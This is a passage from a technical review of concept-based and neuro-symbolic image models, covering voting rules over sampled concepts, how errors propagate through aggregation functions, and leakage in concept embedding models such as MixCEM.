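| (3, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| (4, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

PTM returns 5, which gets 10 of the 12 votes. TMP picks (4, 1) and also returns 5. For MMP, the left digit gets five votes for 4, four for 3 and three for 2, so MMP picks 4. The right digit gets four votes each for 3, 2 and 1. Small random differences break this tie, and only 1 gives the correct sum, so MMP is right about a third of the time. Two samples with the wrong sum, out of 12, are enough to make MMP this unreliable because the competing readings are so evenly matched.

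The same calculation applies to a 2 paired with a 4. Of Half's seven seen pairs, MMP should always get the sum right for the three that contain only 0s and 1s, and a third of the time for the other four, so its accuracy on seen sums should be (3 + 4/3)/7 = 61.9%. The conditional variant is the natural comparison because its training rewards an even spread over the pairs with the right sum. The same reasoning applies to Even-Odd, where each digit has six possible values.

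| Conditional variant, seen pairs | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Half, sums right with MMP | 61.9% | 60.16% |
| Half, digits right in the most frequent pair | 71.4% | 71.16% |
| Even-Odd, sums right with MMP | 21% or more | 25.14% |
| Even-Odd, digits right in the most frequent pair | 21.9% | 20.33% |

The third figure is a rough minimum because Even-Odd produces many ties. It is 21% if ties occur independently for the two digits, and higher if they tend to occur together.

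The calculation contains no number fitted to the results, so the agreement is encouraging. An even mixture of all three groundings would also produce the 71.16%, so that score need not reflect a preference for the intended grounding. The assumption of an even mixture is crude, because the training objective penalises wrong sums and should push the model away from readings that clash. The unconditional variant doesn't fit the calculation, since MMP gets considerably more of its seen sums right. The code is public, and counting how many samples break the sum would test the explanation directly.

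### Why counting digits separately helps on new pairs

On an unseen pair, the neighbour's value misleads the network. The true sum of an unseen pair is never one that either digit had in training, because a digit and a sum together determine the partner. In Even-Odd, for example, a 4 appears in training with a 6, for a sum of 10, and with an 8, for a sum of 12. A 4 needs a 6 to make 10, and that pair is in the training data, so no unseen pair containing a 4 can sum to 10.

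If the network fills in the second digit to complete a sum it learned for the first, the sample is wrong for every unseen pair. All rules that vote on complete pairs or sums should then score close to zero, and on Even-Odd they score between 0.00% and 0.18%. A shortcut that reads each digit consistently gets at least 9.5% of those sums right. Adjusting the second digit to fit the first would explain why these models score lower.

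On Half, the network often can't complete a familiar sum. For example, it would have to read a 3 beside a 0 as a 5, but the values stop at 4. In such cases it may rely on the image itself, which could be why PTM still gets 11% or 28% of the unseen sums right.

In every sampled pair, the network fills in one digit second, so the neighbour's misleading value affects every vote for a sum. But each digit comes first in half of the samples, and those votes depend only on its image. MMP benefits because the neighbour's value affects only half of its votes for each digit.

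Two 2s side by side, an unseen pair in Half, are an example under the same assumptions as before. Of 12 samples, three are (2, 4), three are (4, 2), and two each are (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3). Eight of these sum to 6, so PTM returns 6. MMP counts votes separately for each position. In both positions, 2 gets five votes, 3 gets four and 4 gets three, so MMP returns the correct sum, 4.

An input of two 4s is a counterexample. In training, a 4 appears only in pairs that sum to 6, so the network makes every sample sum to 6. The votes mirror each other, and MMP, like the other rules, returns 6 instead of the correct answer, 8.

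### Conditions for winning and losing

MMP beats PTM on a picture when the correct value of each concept gets more votes than any other value in its position and the learned dependence sends most of the complete vectors to a wrong output. Errors that happen to cancel can replace the first condition, as on Even-Odd, but such cancellation is unreliable.

If the shares of wrong votes for all the concepts add up to less than one half, more than half of the samples get every concept right, and all four rules return the correct output. With two digits, MMP can therefore gain by reading both correctly only if the correct values get, on average, no more than 75% of the votes. With the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, the limit is 97.6%, so MMP has more room to help when there are many concepts, each slightly uncertain.

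When the model's output probabilities are accurate, PTM is the best rule for the output, and MMP does worse on average wherever the two disagree (ties aside). This is roughly the case on seen pairs. MMP also fails if the most frequent values are wrong and their errors don't cancel.

The type of shift also matters. New combinations of familiar digits make the learned dependence wrong, but it would still hold for blurred pictures of the old combinations. It would also be more useful than usual there, because a clear digit could help identify a blurred one. MMP would probably do worse than PTM on such pictures, although van Krieken and colleagues didn't test this.

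This kind of dependence also occurs outside digit tasks. *Moose* (2026) presents a system that learns concepts with the help of a formal ontology, and includes a test on computer-generated pictures of pizzas. All four kinds of pizza in the training data have both anchovies and olives, so a network can do well by treating the two as a unit. Five held-out kinds break this pattern. A model that recognises each topping separately but has learned to report them together would meet both conditions for MMP.

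### How much the gain is worth

On Half, MMP's scores on unseen pairs are well above DeepProbLog's 5.81% and above the 27.8% from always answering 4. A better baseline may be the 37.0% expected from picking one of the three groundings at random. With MMP, the unconditional variant scores above this baseline and the conditional variant scores below it.

On Even-Odd the gain has little practical value. MMP gets 5.39% and 5.27% of the unseen sums right, below the 6.5% from adding two random digits, DeepProbLog's 7.29%, and the 11.9% from always answering 9. Changing the vote recovered only about five points, so most of the failure comes from the concepts.

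Labels help far more than changing the voting rule. With one labelled picture per digit, Soft-PNet reached 92.99% on unseen pairs, and no voting rule comes close to that. However, a new voting rule needs no labels or retraining.

### Switching between the rules

If neither rule is best everywhere, a system could switch between PTM for familiar inputs and MMP for unfamiliar ones. Apparently nobody has tested this, but the published scores show what the switch would have to achieve. Without a switch, MMP is the better choice only when unseen pairs make up a large share of the inputs.

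| | Points lost on seen pairs | Points gained on unseen pairs | Share of unseen pairs at which MMP breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, conditional | 38.96 | 4.70 | 89% |
| Half, unconditional | 19.70 | 33.16 | 37% |
| Even-Odd, conditional | 73.51 | 5.37 | 93% |
| Even-Odd, unconditional | 9.88 | 5.27 | 65% |

Suppose one picture in ten shows an unseen pair, and a detector flags unfamiliar pictures so that the system can switch rules on them. Even if the detector catches every unseen pair, false alarms on familiar pictures reduce accuracy. For the unconditional variant on Half, switching rules improves overall accuracy if the detector wrongly flags fewer than 19% of familiar pictures, which seems achievable. For the conditional variant, the limit is 1.3%. On Even-Odd, the limits are 5.9% and 0.8%, respectively. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to whether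 the two rules disagree.

It isn't obvious what the detector should measure. Measuring agreement among the samples needs no extra computation, but in the examples above it would flag the familiar picture and pass the unfamiliar one. The samples for two 4s agree unanimously on the wrong sum, while those for the familiar 2 and 3 split ten to two. Disagreement between PTM and MMP is no better, since with the conditional variant they disagree on at least 39% of the familiar pictures in Half and 73% in Even-Odd. A separate network that receives both images could estimate how common such a pair was in training, which is at least the relevant quantity.

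A simpler experiment to try first is to have the model predict each digit while the other is still masked, then take the most probable digit from each prediction. Neither prediction would depend on the other digit's value, so this would remove the misleading influence completely, whereas MMP removes only half of it. It would also take a single pass through the network instead of 1,000 samples. It would probably do badly on seen pairs, for the same reasons as MMP.

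### Work since the comparison

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of the four rules. Van Krieken and colleagues presented the diffusion models at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and several later papers discuss the models or rerun them to study other questions.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) uses the same 18 unseen pairs of Half. Its method adds background knowledge to the training objective and makes unlikely concept combinations less probable without forbidding them. The paper discusses the diffusion models but doesn't include them in its comparison. Its own extractor treats the concepts as independent, so TMP and MMP would give the same answers.

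*Moose* runs the diffusion models as one of several pluggable extractors and tries two ways of estimating the training gradient. The held-out pizzas would suit a comparison of voting rules well, but the paper's research questions are about training methods and ontologies.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, retrained the diffusion models on a task with a single digit from 0 to 5 per picture. The output merges 1 with 2, and 3, 4 and 5 with one another. The calibration error on the merged digits was 0.049 after four passes through the training data and 0.021 after 40. With only one digit per picture, the most frequent complete vector is also the most frequent value, so this task can't distinguish TMP from MMP. On a second task, based on XOR, two of 20 runs failed outright.

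Their own method, *orbit-averaging*, averages the extractor's predictions over every relabelling of the concepts that leaves all outputs unchanged. It reached a calibration error of 0.013 after four passes. But an extractor averaged this way is the worst case for MMP. In two-digit XOR, it gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each, so 0 and 1 tie in both positions. If ties go to the lower value, MMP combines 0 with 0 and returns the wrong output, while PTM returns the right one with certainty.

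## Weighted sums, logical rules and prototypes when some concepts are wrong

Voting over samples determines which concepts a system uses, but some of them will be wrong. Whether an error reaches the output depends on the function that maps concepts to outputs. Misreading one digit always changes a sum, but a system that matches each bird to the most similar species may still identify a crow correctly after misreading one of its feather colours.

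Three common aggregation functions are logical rules, weighted sums, and comparison with a stored description of each class, called a *prototype*. To compare them, suppose an image has 20 yes-or-no concepts and the extractor gets each one wrong independently with probability 0.1. On average, it gets two concepts per image wrong.

### Rules that need every concept

A conjunctive rule returns yes only if all its conditions hold. Suppose a rule requires 20 concepts, all of which are present, and the extractor detects each one correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The rule then gives the right answer with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

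The rule often returns no when it should return yes, but rarely makes the reverse error. If one of the 20 concepts is absent, the rule returns yes only if the extractor misreads that concept and reads the other 19 correctly, which happens 1.4% of the time. Rules that join their conditions with "or" have the opposite weakness. A car that stops for any of 20 kinds of obstacle would brake on 88% of empty roads but would miss a single real obstacle only 1.4% of the time. XOR over 20 concepts is worse than either, because every error flips the output. It is right with probability (1 + 0.8^20)/2, or 50.6%.

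Systems that use degrees of truth need a version of "and" that works on scores between 0 and 1. Bortolotti and colleagues tried three versions for Logic Tensor Networks.

| Version of "and" | Calculation | Twenty scores of 0.9 | One of them drops to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiply all the scores | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Łukasiewicz | Add the scores and subtract 19, but never go below 0 | 0 | 0 |

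With a cut-off of 0.5, all of these rules fail when a score is clearly wrong, but they treat slightly uncertain scores differently. The product rejects twenty scores of 0.9, because twenty equal scores must each be at least 0.966 for their product to reach 0.5. The minimum accepts them because it uses only the lowest score. When Bortolotti and colleagues tuned their systems on validation data, the product did best on driving scenes, and the minimum did best on digit sums and on a puzzle with coloured shapes.

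If the scores are accurate probabilities and the concepts are independent, the product is the chance that all the concepts are present. If the concepts may be dependent, the minimum is the highest value this chance can have, and the Łukasiewicz version is the lowest.

### Weighted sums and their margins

A linear label head computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each class and returns the class with the highest sum. The *margin* is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The output becomes wrong when the concept errors together reduce the margin below zero, so the number of errors a weighted sum can tolerate depends on which concepts are wrong.

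Suppose two classes differ on seven of the 20 concepts. Each of the seven adds its weight to the margin when it is right and subtracts it when it is wrong. If all seven weights are 1, the margin starts at 7 and every error reduces it by 2. The right class stays ahead after any three errors, and the sum fails 0.27% of the time. If one weight is 5 and the other six are 1, the margin starts at 11, but an error in the heavy concept reduces it to 1, and one more error makes it negative. This sum fails 4.7% of the time, about 17 times as often, although the right class stays ahead after five errors as long as the heavy concept is right.

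Unequal weights can still be the right choice. If errors are independent and the two classes are equally common, the best weight for a concept with error rate e is proportional to log((1 − e)/e). A concept that is wrong 1% of the time should then count about twice as much as one that is wrong 10% of the time. A head trained on the extractor's predictions can learn such weights, but after a shift, the extractor may start to mispredict the concept with the most weight.

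### Class prototypes

A prototype classifier stores one list of yes-or-no values per class and returns the class whose list is closest to the extractor's scores. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, learn these lists from data and measure distance as

d(ĉ, p) = Σ_k |ĉ_k − p_k|

Here ĉ_k is the extractor's score for concept k, and p_k is the prototype's value, 0 or 1. A score of 0.7 for a concept that should be present adds 0.3 to the distance.

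If every pair of prototypes differs on at least seven concepts, the classifier can correct any three errors, because the scores are then at distance 3 from the right prototype and at least 4 from every other. In the example with 20 concepts, the extractor makes three errors or fewer 87% of the time, so the classifier is right at least that often, however many classes there are. Its actual accuracy is usually higher, because an error on a concept that two classes share brings the scores no closer to the wrong class. With ten classes, its accuracy is at least 97.5%.

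Error-correcting codes in telecommunications also work by leaving most combinations unused. Twenty yes-or-no values have 1,048,576 combinations, but a set in which every two combinations differ in at least seven values can contain at most 512 of them. Many reasoning tasks don't leave combinations unused in this way. In digit addition, changing one digit always changes the sum, so no function that adds correctly can also correct a misread digit. Weighted sums and rules with a single prototype per class fail on XOR for a different reason, which is that they can't represent it.

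A prototype classifier is a linear label head that can't put most of its weight on a few concepts. Because p_k is always 0 or 1, |ĉ_k − p_k| equals p_k + (1 − 2p_k)ĉ_k, so the distance to a prototype is a weighted sum in which every concept has a weight of 1 or −1.

### Errors that come together

Under a distribution shift, errors in different concepts are seldom independent. Fog or blur makes many concepts harder to detect at once. Most extractors also compute all their concepts from one shared representation of the image, so a change in that representation changes many scores together. Reasoning shortcuts make errors more dependent, as do concepts that the extractor has learned to report as a pair.

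The next table keeps 20 concepts with a 10% error rate each and changes only how the errors fall.

| Pattern of errors | Rule that needs all 20 | Prototypes at least 7 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | At least 87% |
| Exactly two in every image | 0% | 100% |
| Four in half of the images, none in the rest | 50% | At least 50% |
| All 20 in a tenth of the images, none in the rest | 90% | 90% |

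Concept accuracy alone can't predict the output accuracy of the conjunctive rule or the prototypes, which also depends on how errors are distributed across images. The conjunctive rule does better when errors are concentrated in a few images, which leaves the others with none, while the prototypes do better when errors are spread evenly. The third row is the worst case for the prototypes' guarantee, since with two errors per image on average, at most half of the images can contain four or more.

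### Prototypes against logistic regression

Zhang, Barry and Brandao compared their prototypes with logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum classifier, on three data sets. Both classifiers learned from the predictions of the same frozen extractor.

| | Classes | Concepts | Concepts right | Logistic regression | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 312 | 94.86% | 76.46% | 76.01% |
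| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 5 | 7 | 88.38% | 66.33% | 64.81% |
| RIVAL10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 18 | 99.71% | 99.17% | 98.96% |

They then corrupted between 0% and 50% of the concepts in each test image. They picked the concepts at random, moved each score to a random value on the other side of 0.5, and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy fell for both heads, but less for the prototypes on all three data sets, most clearly at moderate and high corruption. The paper reports these results only as curves, without numerical values. Logistic regression is slightly more accurate on clean scores, so the prototypes do better only when some concepts are corrupted.

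Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that heavy weights amplify errors, agrees with the calculation above. However, random corruption spreads errors evenly, which is the pattern that suits prototypes best. The comparison also includes only one version of logistic regression, and a version trained on corrupted scores might close the gap.

On Derm7pt, the guarantee covers at most one error, because five lists of seven yes-or-no values can't all differ from one another in more than four values. Any advantage beyond that comes from errors that happen to fall on concepts where they don't make the output wrong.

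Tolerance to wrong concepts also means that a system needs more corrections before its output changes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced wrong concept scores one at a time until the output became right, the prototypes needed slightly more replacements than logistic regression with the same method of choosing concepts.

A prototype classifier can also decline to answer when the scores are far from every class. Zhang and colleagues set the distance limit so that the answer should include the right class for 95% of images. On CUB, the classifier gave no answer for 53.3% of the test images and was right on 94.97% of the rest, so it included the right species for only about 44% of all images. The same calculation gives about 65% for logistic regression. The 95% target assumes that the images used to set the limit resemble the test images, but on CUB accuracy was much lower in testing than in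 training.

### New traffic rules

In the ambulance test on SDD-OIA, the computer-generated traffic scenes, Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a fifth system, based on the vision-language model CLIP. In this system, a small network predicts the driving decision directly from CLIP's description of the image, without a program. The table compares all five systems, with scores averaged over ten training runs.

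| | Output F1, original rules | Output F1, emergency rules | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.09 | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.45 ± 0.05 | Pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Plain network | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.19 | Small network without pretraining |
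| CLIP | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | Frozen CLIP |

CLIP scores highest under the new rules, although it learned only the old ones. Its score of 0.81 suggests that the old and new rules agree on most of the 1,000 test scenes. If so, the rule change alone can't explain why the plain network lost half its score. The test scenes may also contain a different mix of objects, which a network without pretraining would handle worse.

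The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the aggregation rule. They use three kinds of image network, and only the bottleneck model was trained with concept labels, which covered nine of the 21 concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck model's low starting score to its linear layer, which they consider too simple for the traffic rules.

DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks are the most closely matched pair, since both use the same image network and neither uses concept labels. The gap of 0.10 between them under the new rules is larger than variation between training runs would normally produce. But each system trained its own extractor with its own loss, learning rate and batch size, so the gap may come from the extractors rather than from how the systems combine concepts.

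### Changing concepts in generated images

A more controlled experiment changes a chosen number of concepts and leaves the rest of the image alone. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this using an image generator with its own concept layer. They switched 1, 2, 5 or 10 of these concepts at random, generated the new image, and checked whether a classifier changed its answer. They tested a plain ResNet-50 and a concept bottleneck model built on the same network, using only images on which the two had agreed before the change.

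| Concepts switched | Birds (CUB), plain | Birds (CUB), bottleneck | RIVAL-10, plain | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.22% | 6.13% |

The table shows how often the answer changed, which depended heavily on the data set and very little on the classifier. On the bird data, the bottleneck model's answer changed slightly more often at every level, but only the difference at five concepts remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

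A changed answer may still be correct, because a bird with a different wing colour and beak may look more like another species. With 200 similar species, changing a few attributes is often enough to make a bird resemble another species more closely, whereas the ten RIVAL-10 classes differ from each other much more.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding classes to RIVAL-10. Switching five concepts changed 13.8% of the plain network's answers and 10.5% of the bottleneck model's when five similar classes were added, but only about 1% of each model's answers when the five added classes were dissimilar. Spacing between classes therefore matters for learned classifiers much as it does for prototypes. Adding concepts had no consistent effect. Switching ten concepts changed slightly fewer of the bottleneck model's answers than the plain network's when there were 27 concepts, and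 slightly more when there were 36.

The experiment tests the extractor and the label head together. The researchers switch concepts inside the generator, and the bottleneck model then reads its own concepts from the new image. So one switch may change several of the concepts it reads, or none. The images are also synthetic, and real photographs may give different results.

### Corrupted photographs

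In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) damaged real photographs instead. They applied ten types of corruption, including noise, fog, blur and dead pixels, at five levels of severity to images from CUB and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then tested three bottleneck models trained only on clean images. At the highest severity, averaged over all ten types, the models scored as follows:

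| | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 70% | 27% | 76% | 16% |
| Label-free CBM | 75% | 35% | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72% | 32% | 78% | 29% |

All three models use the same frozen CLIP network to describe each image with 512 numbers and compute every concept score from those numbers, so errors in the scores cannot be independent in practice. Two of the models have 4,589 concepts on ImageNet, each a projection of the 512 numbers, so their scores can vary in at most 512 independent directions. A corruption that changes the 512 numbers shifts thousands of scores at once, so having many concepts protects far less than the prototype calculation implies.

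The description changed only moderately, with an average cosine similarity to the clean version of 0.72 on ImageNet, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of the images. Part of the reason in DCBM is that its 2,048 ImageNet concepts have nearly equal scores, and the model divides each score by its usual spread, which is tiny. For one cockatoo image with random missing pixels, the top concept's score fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After the division, the drop was from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an American egret.

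A new top concept may still be correct, because Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with those for the clean image, not with human labels. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the loss of output accuracy.

Corruption changed the scores of some concepts much more than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the average change in each concept's score between clean and corrupted versions of the same training images. They then removed the least stable concepts and retrained the linear head on clean images. At medium severity, this raised accuracy on corrupted test images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped.

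An ordinary linear classifier using the same 512 numbers, without concepts, still did better. At medium corruption severity, it classified 56.7% of the ImageNet images correctly, compared with 53.2% for the best unpruned bottleneck model. On CUB, the figures were 59.1% and 50.8%. Predicting through named concepts lowered these models' accuracy on both corrupted and clean images.

### Wrong concept labels in training

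Concepts can also be wrong before any shift, because the people or models that label them make mistakes. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped a share of the yes-or-no concept labels and the same share of output labels. They then trained bottleneck models with a linear head on the noisy data, including a version of AwA2, a set of animal pictures.

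| Labels flipped | CUB, concepts right | CUB, outputs right | AwA2, concepts right | AwA2, outputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

Flipping only the concept labels did nearly as much damage as flipping both kinds of label. On CUB, which has 112 concepts in this experiment, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, so the number of wrong concepts per bird rose from about four to about 16. On AwA2, concept accuracy fell by three points, but output accuracy halved.

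Although the flips were spread evenly, the errors were not. About 23% of the CUB concepts lost more accuracy than average. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights all belonged to this group, which is unfavourable for a weighted sum because the errors are concentrated in the concepts that it weights most heavily.

The label head had also learned the wrong weights, so perfect concepts would repair only part of the damage. When Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value at test time, the model trained on clean labels got 99.8% of the birds right, while the model trained with 40% of the labels flipped got 53.1%. Training the network to be less sensitive to small changes in its parameters raised output accuracy on CUB from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise, but only from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%.

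### When concepts and label head are wrong together

A learned label head, unlike a fixed program, can adapt to whatever wrong concepts the extractor produces. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call the result a *joint reasoning shortcut* in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The system reaches the best possible training score, but its concepts, its label head or both differ from the intended ones. The term excludes consistent renaming, where the extractor swaps two values everywhere and the head swaps them back, because a person can correct the names.

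In one example, the system takes two digits and outputs whether their sum is odd. The training data includes even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but none with an even digit first and an odd digit second. The extractor can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, and the head can learn to subtract the second value from the first.

| Digits | Extracted concepts | Learned head: subtract | Given program: is the sum odd? | Right output |
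|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 7 (unseen) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In this task, the given program produces the right output on the unseen pair even though the concepts are crude and wrong, while the learned head produces a meaningless output from the same concepts. A learned head cannot be relied on to keep the output correct when the concepts are wrong and the training data fit more than one rule.

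Learning the head also creates far more shortcuts. For this task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the program is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns the head as well. They prove that if there are no joint shortcuts in which the system is certain of every concept vector and output, there are none in which it is unsure either. The proof assumes that the head never becomes more confident when the extractor splits its probability between two concept vectors with different outputs. They also tested common remedies for ordinary shortcuts on systems with learned heads, and even combinations of several often failed.

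The error-tolerance calculations don't apply to a joint shortcut, because they assume that the function is right and only its inputs are wrong. Correcting the concepts by hand may not fix the output. If a person changes the extracted 1 and 0 to the true digits, 7 and 2, the subtracting head returns 5, which isn't a valid output.

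## Models that pass extra information around the concepts

Correcting concepts by hand can fail even when the label head has learned the right function, because many recent models also give the label head information from outside the concepts. This extra information raises accuracy on familiar images, but a person can't correct it when it is wrong on unfamiliar ones.

A person can look at the picture and correct a wrong concept value, and the label head then recomputes the output. Most papers call this correction an *intervention*. In a plain concept bottleneck model, the label head receives only the concept scores, so setting a score to 0 or 1 removes all the information the network had encoded in it.

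### What a short concept list costs

A label head that receives only concepts can't separate two classes with the same concept values. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers accuracy by removing concepts from the bird data set CUB and the animal data set AwA2. The table shows each model's accuracy on clean images.

| | Concepts | Ordinary network | Plain bottleneck | Concept embedding model |
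|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, full list | 112 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| CUB, short list | 22 | 71.4% | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AwA2, full list | 85 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| AwA2, short list | 9 | 89.3% | 76.3% | 90.1% |

With the short lists, the plain bottleneck falls 13 to 15 points behind an ordinary network, while the concept embedding model still beats it. *Concept embedding models*, which *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced, compute two vectors from the image for each concept i, one for "present" and one for "absent". They mix the two according to the predicted probability p_i that the concept is present:

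e_i = p_i · e_i⁺(x) + (1 − p_i) · e_i⁻(x)

These vectors usually have 16 or 32 numbers each, so they can carry details to the label head that no listed concept describes. *Hybrid* bottleneck models do this more explicitly, by adding unlabelled numbers beside the concept scores.

*Leakage* means that a concept's representation carries information that the concept's true value doesn't. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes this as

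I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

Here Ĉ_i is the representation, C_i is the true value and Y is the output. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A representation can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) reports both kinds of leakage in concept embedding models.

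Plain bottlenecks probably also pass extra information, through the exact values of their concept scores. A "stripes" score of 0.93 instead of 0.97 can help the model identify the species, and that information is lost when a person replaces the score with 1. With the short AwA2 list, correcting all nine concepts on clean images lowered the plain model's accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%.

Even a complete list of concepts doesn't guarantee that the label head will rely on them. Debot and Marra (2025) give the example of XOR in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A linear label head can't represent XOR, so the model has to use the extra signal to get every case right.

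### Why correcting every concept may not be enough

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the term *leakage poisoning* for leaked information that goes out of distribution with the image and keeps corrections from working. Suppose one entry of the "present" vector for stripes is close to 2 on familiar photographs, and the label head was trained on such values. On a noisy photograph of a zebra, the network computes 0.3 instead. A person who marks the stripes as present sets p_i to 1, which selects the "present" vector, but the entry is still 0.3 because the network computes it from the noisy image.

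Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this by setting up to 10% of the colour values in each test image to their minimum or maximum. On AwA2 with the full concept list, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 20.2% for the concept embedding model and from 87.5% to 16.0% for the plain bottleneck. When they then replaced all 85 concepts with their true values, accuracy rose to 99.5% for the plain bottleneck but only 44.8% for the concept embedding model.

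The plain bottleneck also scores 99.5% on clean images after all corrections. The noisy test images are copies of the clean ones with the same true concepts, so the label head receives the same input for both. The two accuracies must be equal, however strong the noise is.

The extra signal thus raises accuracy on familiar data and lowers it on shifted data, while switching from PTM to MMP does the reverse. But the loss on shifted data depends on somebody making corrections. Without corrections, the plain bottleneck and the concept embedding model each did better on noisy images in three of the six tasks tested.

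### Two requirements that conflict

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues want a model to meet two requirements. *Completeness-agnosticism* means that the model predicts familiar outputs well even if the concept list leaves out something important. *Bounded intervenability* means that after any set of corrections, the model does at least as well as someone who knows only the corrected concepts, even on shifted images.

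To write these formally, let A_ID(S) and A_OOD(S) be the model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data after correcting the concepts in a set S, and let ∅ be the empty set. Their experiments test approximately the following conditions:

- Completeness-agnosticism: A_ID(∅) is about as high as the accuracy of an ordinary network, whichever concepts are on the list.
- Bounded intervenability: A_OOD(S) ≥ B(S) for every S, where B(S) is the accuracy of always choosing the most probable output given the true values of the concepts in S.

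If the concept list is incomplete, a model needs information from the image that the concepts don't contain to meet the first requirement. To meet the second, it must keep that information from misleading the label head when the image is unfamiliar. A plain bottleneck fails the first requirement because it restricts this information for every image. Concept embedding models always pass it on, so they fail the second. Meeting both requires a signal whose strength depends on the image.

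The second requirement barely constrains a system that runs without human help. With no corrections, B(∅) is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, about 0.5% for the 200 bird species.

### MixCEM: a fixed part and a part that can fade

MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, splits each concept vector in two. The *global embedding* g_i⁺ is the same for every image. The *residual* r_i⁺(x) depends on the image, and a gate reduces it when the network is unsure about the concept:

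e_i⁺(x) = g_i⁺ + (1 − H(p_i)) · r_i⁺(x)

The "absent" vector has the same form. H is the entropy in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The binary entropy of p is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the network is certain. The gate therefore blocks the whole residual when p is 0.5, and lets through 53% of it at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99.

In the zebra example, suppose the global part is 2 and the noisy image produces a residual of −1.7. If the network gives stripes a probability of 0.6, only 3% of the residual passes. After the correction, the label head receives 1.95, close to its expected input. As described in the paper, the correction replaces p_i only in the step that mixes the two vectors, while the gate still uses the network's own probability. If the gate used the corrected value, every correction would set the entropy to zero and open the gate completely.

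Training minimises the sum of three terms:

task loss + λ_c · concept loss + λ_p · task loss with global embeddings only

The last term mixes the global embeddings according to the true concept values and leaves out the residuals, so the label head also learns to predict from the concepts alone. Training also corrects each concept with probability 0.25 and drops residuals at random. At test time, the model averages 50 predictions with different residuals dropped. In most tasks, a final step adjusts the concept probabilities on labelled validation images to match the actual accuracy better.

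### Accuracy after all corrections

The experiments cover the four CUB and AwA2 tasks, plus CIFAR-10 and CelebA. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and 143 concepts labelled by a vision-language model. In the CelebA task, models predict a combination of eight facial attributes, but only six of them are provided as concepts. Each score is an average over three training runs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the settings on familiar validation images, so they didn't tune the models to the noise.

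The comparison includes two other models that use vectors. IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained more thoroughly with corrections. ProbCBM replaces a corrected concept's vector with a learned average, so no information from the image remains once a person has corrected every concept. The last column shows B(S) for the full set of concepts, estimated with a separate network that receives only true concept values.

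| Noisy images, all concepts corrected | Plain bottleneck | ProbCBM | Concept embedding | IntCEM | MixCEM | Concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
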